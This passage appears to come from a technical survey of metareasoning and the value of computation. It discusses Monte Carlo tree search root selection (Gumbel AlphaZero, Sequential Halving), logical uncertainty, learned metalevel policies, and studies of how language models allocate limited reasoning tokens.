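Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, propose values of computation that extend below the root of the search tree. They argue that the usual formula makes an agent stop computing too early, because it counts a computation as useful only if it might change the first move. That formula compares the value of the best move after the computation with the updated value of the previously preferred move. Sezener and Dayan instead use the preferred move's value from before the computation.

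The difference matters when a computation improves the plan that follows the first move. Suppose the favourite move leads to a position with two follow-ups, each estimated at 0.6, while every other first move is worth 0.3. A computation will show whether one of the follow-ups is worth 0.8 or 0.4, which are equally likely. The favourite remains best in both cases, so the usual formula gives the computation a value of zero. But half the time the player can choose a follow-up worth 0.8 instead of 0.6, so the computation is worth 0.1. This assumes that the player can't wait and run the same computation after the first move.

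The two formulas agree for choices with no later moves, such as the one between an arm worth 0.7 and an untried arm, because on average a computation doesn't change the estimate of the favourite. Sezener and Dayan's formula would also give a single sample no value there. In their own method, they avoid this problem by assuming normally distributed results, which have no upper limit, so one sample always has some chance of changing the choice.

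They also distinguish two ways to value a move. The static value is what the move is worth if the agent does no more computing before its later choices, and the dynamic value is what it is worth if the agent resolves all remaining uncertainty first. For example, a player may enter a room with two boxes or a room with five, and may keep the contents of one box. If each box holds a random amount between 0 and 1, both rooms have a static value of 0.5. The dynamic values are 2/3 and 5/6, because a player who can look inside every box before choosing benefits from having more of them. If the agent can do only limited further computing, the true value lies between the static and dynamic values.

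Sezener and Dayan tested these values on artificial trees with 128 arms at the bottom, allowing at most 128 samples. When the arms' values were correlated, the static rule, which was the only method tested that could use the correlations, had the lowest regret, beating Hay and colleagues' rule among others. Without correlations, it tied with a Bayesian version of UCT, and both beat the rest. In peg solitaire on a 4×4 board, the static rule did best with small budgets, and the dynamic rule matched the best competing method with large ones.

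The main drawback is the amount of computation the calculations themselves require. Sezener and Dayan say their method may be worthwhile only when each simulation is computationally demanding.

### Selection at the root in later programs

Later programs have adopted the idea that the root is a selection problem, though most use different rules. The main example builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2018 program for Go, chess and shogi, which uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. AlphaZero still chose its simulations at the root with a relative of UCB1. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022), Danihelka, Guez and colleagues argue that simple regret is what matters at the root, citing earlier work by Hay and Russell and by Tolpin and Shimony.

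Their version, Gumbel AlphaZero, first draws a set of different moves at random, favouring those to which the network gives a higher probability. It then divides the simulations among them by Sequential Halving, a method designed for selection problems. With 16 moves and 200 simulations, there are four rounds of 50 simulations. Each move gets about three in the first round, and then the program drops the worse half. The remaining eight get about six each, the next four about twelve, and the last two 25 each. The program plays the better of the last two. Danihelka and colleagues also tried the UCB variant from *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, but found Sequential Halving easier to tune.

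The random draw solves a separate problem, which is that searching only the most likely moves can make the program play worse than the network alone. Suppose three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing a move with these probabilities is worth 0.2 on average, but a search that examines only the two most likely moves gets 0. Danihelka and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well on average as the network alone, provided the search evaluates moves correctly.

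Danihelka and colleagues also applied the method to MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns the rules of a game. In 9×9 Go, the new version learned reliably with two simulations per move during training, while the original failed with 16 or fewer. We can learn little about Sequential Halving from this result, because two simulations leave almost nothing to divide. In Atari games, where the program also learned from two simulations, they left out Sequential Halving with 18 or fewer simulations, and they credit the random draw. They say AlphaZero already works well with many simulations.

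A language-model experiment gives more direct evidence for Sequential Halving. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) used tree search to choose successive reasoning steps for Llama 2, a small language model from 2023. It compared AlphaZero's search with ReSCALE, an adaptation of Gumbel AlphaZero, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers (Game24). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

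| Search budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero search | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero search | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

With the large budget, AlphaZero's search became less accurate, while ReSCALE continued to improve. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that AlphaZero's search concentrated on a few steps and neglected possibly better ones. In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Replacing Sequential Halving with AlphaZero's rule lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, while removing the random noise lowered it by 1.7. AlphaZero's decline with the large budget resembles Bubeck and colleagues' result that, when there are many samples, rules designed for cumulative regret are outperformed at selection, although that result concerns much simpler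 problems.

Sequential Halving must be given the total number of simulations in advance, so it doesn't decide when to stop. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) justifies using it at the root by noting that programs often know their budget. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) uses the method to generate objects that must satisfy constraints, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses it to play a puzzle game.

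Gumbel AlphaZero was still a baseline for new work in October 2026. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) tested an improvement to it in 9×9 Go and chess. After the search, their version multiplies each move's estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² measures the error in the estimate and τ² measures how much they expect true advantages to vary. A noisy estimate therefore has less influence, much as the uniform prior in the Bernoulli model keeps the estimate for an arm with few samples close to 1/2.

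## What the theory asks of an agent with limited computation

The theory tells an agent to keep computing as long as it can expect further computation to improve its action by more than the computation costs, and then to act. This advice rests on four premises:

- A computation matters only through the action the agent finally takes.
- The agent knows what a computation costs, and the cost never changes.
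- The agent has sound probabilities for the results of its computations.
- Choosing computations takes almost no computation itself.

### Computations with other effects

Go programs like Pachi reuse simulations on later moves, which violates the theory's premise that only the final choice matters. Suppose a simulation is worth 0.0001 for the current move and takes time worth 0.0002. Under the theory, the program should stop. But if there is a 30% chance that the simulation will be relevant to the next move, where it would be worth 0.0005, its total value is 0.00025 and the program should run it. Hay and colleagues considered including this future value, but concluded that it would require a nontrivial extension of the theory.

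The premise fails more seriously when thinking changes the world. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), give the example of a drone that must either spend power to stay in place while it plans or let gravity move it. They therefore treat thinking as an action with its own physical effects. In one of their tests, wind blew the agent away from its goal whenever it stopped to plan, so planning for one to three steps at the start and never again was close to the best policy. Their metareasoning program gained little because the agent sometimes drifted into unfamiliar places, where it stopped to think again and drifted further.

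*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) makes the premise a condition for using the theory. Its framework covers any finite procedure whose internal steps matter only through the final output and the resources they use. It does not cover procedures that alternate between deliberating and acting. The framework is otherwise more general than Hay and colleagues' model, because computations can use different amounts of resources, reveal further computations, or be used to prove that an answer is optimal.

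Tuisov also shows that an agent that simply seeks information can choose very badly. Suppose an agent must guess two hidden bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 0.02. The second is 1 with probability 0.1, and the penalty is 1. Revealing the first bit gives more information (1 bit, compared with 0.47), but it reduces the expected penalty by only 0.01, while revealing the second reduces it by 0.1. Shrinking the first penalty makes the ratio between these reductions arbitrarily large. But if a computation gives very little information about what matters to the decision, computing once and then stopping can't have much value.

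### Costs and deadlines

Hay and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cost per computation is a simplification. Their Go program can save simulations for later moves, so the real cost of running one now is whatever it would have been worth later. That value depends on positions the program hasn't reached yet, and they were unsure whether anyone could estimate it accurately.

The cost of thinking can also depend on where the agent is. In another of Lin and colleagues' tests, thinking cost 100 units at the starting point and 10 elsewhere. The agent did well by moving away quickly and planning later. A rule with one fixed cost would give it no reason to move before planning.

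A deadline affects the value of a computation as well as its cost. In the earlier choice between a known arm worth 0.7 and an untried one, a free sample is worth taking if there is time for a second sample and worthless otherwise. An agent that knows the deadline can include the remaining time in the state. If it doesn't know the deadline, it also needs probabilities for when time will run out.

The budget can even change which kind of computation is best. In an example from Zhang's *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026), a program reads a text as it arrives, but sees the question only at the end, half a second before the answer is due. It can index everything, which takes 3.25 seconds of processor time and always lets it answer in time. Or it can guess the question and prepare for that one, which takes at most 2.75 seconds but meets the deadline only if the guess is right. Indexing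 is better when 3.5 seconds are available, but with only 2.75 the program can't finish the full index and has to guess.

### Probabilities for the results of reasoning

The probabilities are fairly easy to justify for simulations, because the agent learns each arm's success rate as it samples. In a search tree, that rate isn't exactly fixed, because a move's results change as UCT finds better replies deeper down. Hay and colleagues ignored this change and found that their rule still worked well.

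Many computations, such as checking whether a chess sacrifice forces mate, involve no chance. The answer follows logically from the rules and the position, which the player already knows. In standard probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. An agent that is certain of the rules and the position must therefore be certain of everything they imply, including the results of computations it hasn't run. Running them could never change its beliefs, so every deterministic computation would have zero value. For these computations to have value, the agent must be uncertain about logical facts, which standard probability theory doesn't allow.

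Hay and colleagues' model avoids the contradiction by treating each computation's result as a random variable, but it doesn't specify how to obtain the probabilities. An agent can estimate them from how similar computations turned out before. Lin and colleagues, for example, assume that another round of planning will change an estimate by no more than the last round did. Tuisov warns that in deterministic search a wrong model can lead an agent to rank computations incorrectly.

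Such errors can be hard to discover. Suppose two players each have to choose between a safe move worth 0.5 and a sacrifice that either wins or loses by force. A complete analysis is worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 to the first player, who thinks the sacrifice has a 10% chance of working, but only 0.005 to the second, who thinks the chance is 1%. If running the analysis lowers utility by 0.02, the second player never runs the analysis that would show whether the sacrifice works.

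I. J. Good addressed the problem with what he called dynamic probability, which can change through thinking alone. One example is a chess player's probability of winning from a given position. The concept justifies uncertainty about logical facts but gives little guidance on what the probabilities should be.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices meet the standard if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no efficient method can predict certain very distant digits of pi, the prices will eventually give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten, long before anyone could calculate the digits. They proved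 that an algorithm can meet this standard, but theirs is far too slow to use and its guarantees apply only in the long run, so an agent deciding whether to think for another second can't use it directly.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) drops the requirement to assign probabilities to logical statements. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and estimates the reward of each option it chooses. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. It must also keep testing any efficient strategy whose predicted reward repeatedly exceeds the agent's own estimate, unless the strategy's record fails to support those predictions. This is closer to what metareasoning needs, because an option could be a way of thinking, judged by its results minus a penalty for the time it takes. But this theory too gives only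 long-run guarantees, and learning from trials is little help with a decision the agent makes only once.

Logical uncertainty is also a topic in AI safety research, and Soares and Fallenstein listed it among the open problems in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 research agenda. They argued that real systems can't know all the consequences of their beliefs, so a theory of ideal reasoners, who do know them, is not enough to justify confidence in how a highly capable system will reason.

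### Who decides how long to metareason?

Choosing a computation is itself a computation, so an agent that optimises its thinking should also decide how long to spend optimising it. Making that decision takes time too, which leads to an infinite regress.

Lin and colleagues show how difficult metareasoning is even one level above choosing actions. They consider an agent that can pause its planning algorithm after any step, then either run another step or take the action the planner currently recommends. The state of this metareasoning problem combines the state of the world with the internal state of the planner, so if the world has 1,000 states and the planner runs for a million steps, the problem can have a billion states.

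They prove that solving this problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner. But their method first runs the planner to the end to find out what it would do, so it saves the agent no planning time. The proof doesn't exclude a faster method. Still, Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical in general, because it takes appreciably more computation than the planning it is supposed to guide, and deciding how to divide time between metareasoning and planning starts the regress.

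In practice, they stop the regress by assuming, as the myopic policy does, that the agent will think for at most one more cycle. The work per decision then grows only in proportion to the number of available actions. In a windy grid world with a poor initial plan, their program beat even the best-tuned simple rules. It performed worse when it looked several cycles ahead, because errors in the predictions accumulated. The myopic policy's short horizon can therefore be an advantage when the agent has to guess the probabilities, though it is a weakness when the agent knows them exactly.

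Bounded optimality is a more principled reply. It is a standard for the results of the whole program, so the agent doesn't have to justify its way of choosing computations while it runs. A designer or training process can find a good metalevel policy in advance, and the agent then follows it.

This stops the regress at run time, but someone still has to search for the policy and decide when to stop searching. The reply is convincing when the agent faces the same kind of decision many times. If training takes ten hours and saves one second per decision, the time saved equals the training time after 36,000 decisions. The reply is much less convincing for an agent facing a new kind of problem, where a policy trained on old ones may not work. Training also finds a good policy only among those it searches, and that policy may not be the best program the machine could run.

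### Policies learned in advance

In *Learning to select computations*, Frederick Callaway and colleagues trained such policies. The benefit of computing further is at least the benefit of computing once and then acting, and at most the value of perfect information. Their policy estimates the value of a computation by taking a weighted average of these two quantities and the value of perfect information about only the relevant facts, then subtracting a weighted cost. Training only has to find good weights, and it does so by trying different ones and measuring the results.

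They compared the learned policy with other policies on choices among two to five Bernoulli arms, and on planning problems where the agent takes a penalty to reveal rewards of 1 or −1 along the branches of a tree. The scores are average rewards minus the penalties for computing.

| Policy | Choosing among arms | Planning trees (per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.6596 | Not computed for large trees |
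| Blinkered | 0.6559 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.6535 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the arms, the learned policy reached 99.1% of the optimal score, but an agent that does no computing would average 0.5. Above that baseline, the learned policy achieved about 96% of the possible gain and the myopic policy about 63%. The blinkered policy did slightly better than the learned one, so learning did not produce better choices here.

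Learning helped more in the trees, where Callaway and colleagues compared the learned policy with their recursive version of the blinkered policy. Each reward can be hidden, known to be good or known to be bad, so a tree of height 3 with 15 rewards has about 14 million possible states of knowledge, and a tree of height 6 has more than 10^60. The researchers could compute the optimal policy only for heights 2 and 3, where the learned policy scored 0.367 and the optimal one 0.373.

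Another test counted the time spent on metareasoning. In it, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each simulation of one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits costs 20, so the manager should evacuate if the probability of a hit is above 5%. That probability starts at 10%. One simulation that shows no serious damage lowers it to exactly 5%, which leaves the manager indifferent, and a second lowers it to 3.3%, so it takes at least two simulations of a city to improve the decision about it.

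The learned policy needed only a few milliseconds to choose a simulation. Even when Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, metareasoning displaced at most one simulation. Metareasoning led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities, however long a simulation took, and the advantage was larger with 30 cities. The comparison excludes training time and uses a weak alternative, so it shows only that choosing simulations carefully can be worth the time it takes. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work.

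Hay's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, which Russell supervised, applied reinforcement learning to tree search in the board game Hex. The learned policy decides how to move through the search tree using information such as how often the program has visited a position and how its simulations turned out. Training started from UCT, a good hand-designed rule, and found policies that beat it when the number of computations was small, without having to solve the metalevel problem exactly.

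### Language models with limited thinking time

Language models that reason before answering face a similar choice, since each additional token may improve the answer but takes time and money. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) used the value of computation to train two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The reward for a chain of reasoning was the increase it produced in the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the chain's length. If two chains both raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the shorter one gets the higher reward.

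For each question, the model writes four reasoning chains, and training keeps those with above-average rewards. This differs from the theory's stopping rule, because a chain can be better than the other three and still not be worth the computation it takes. The reward also depends on the correct answer, which the model won't have after training, so training has to teach it to recognise in advance when reasoning will help.

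The trained models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens than models trained with a standard method that rewards only correct answers, with similar or slightly higher accuracy. The smaller model's reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under the standard method. For the larger model, the difference was 36% under both methods, so its reasoning became shorter overall but no better adapted to difficulty. De Sabbata and colleagues haven't tested the method on agents that act over many steps.

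Dividing effort among several problems seems to be harder. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. Each question showed how many points it was worth. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (7B and 14B), Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B), and previews of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

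The models mostly worked through the questions in the order presented, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two orders. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it was only 0.00 to 0.11, depending on the length of the exam. In one version of the ten-question exam, about a third of the reasoning went to questions the same model had failed even with a large separate budget. On 20-question exams, every model would have scored higher by splitting its tokens equally among the questions.

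Asking the models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions but didn't make them favour the valuable ones. At 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions instead of 40%, while the correlation between points and effort fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Fan and colleagues therefore conclude that being good at solving individual problems doesn't imply being good at deciding which ones deserve effort.

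Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, found similar weaknesses in a wider group of 20 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families. Before starting, each model had to plan which problems to attempt and how many tokens to give each one, with a total budget of half the tokens it had needed to attempt them all. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best possible plan, the average score was 0.10 when the token allocations were only advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the random baseline didn't involve predicting how many tokens each problem would need. Neither study includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so newer models may do better.

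Much of the loss arose because the models predicted poorly how much computation each problem would need. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept the models' choice and order of problems but gave each problem the amount it had been measured to use plus 20%, they recovered 89% of the difference between advisory and binding allocations. Dividing the budget equally among the chosen problems recovered 57%. The theory assumes that an agent knows the cost of its computations, but allocations based on these models' predictions often did worse than an equal split.
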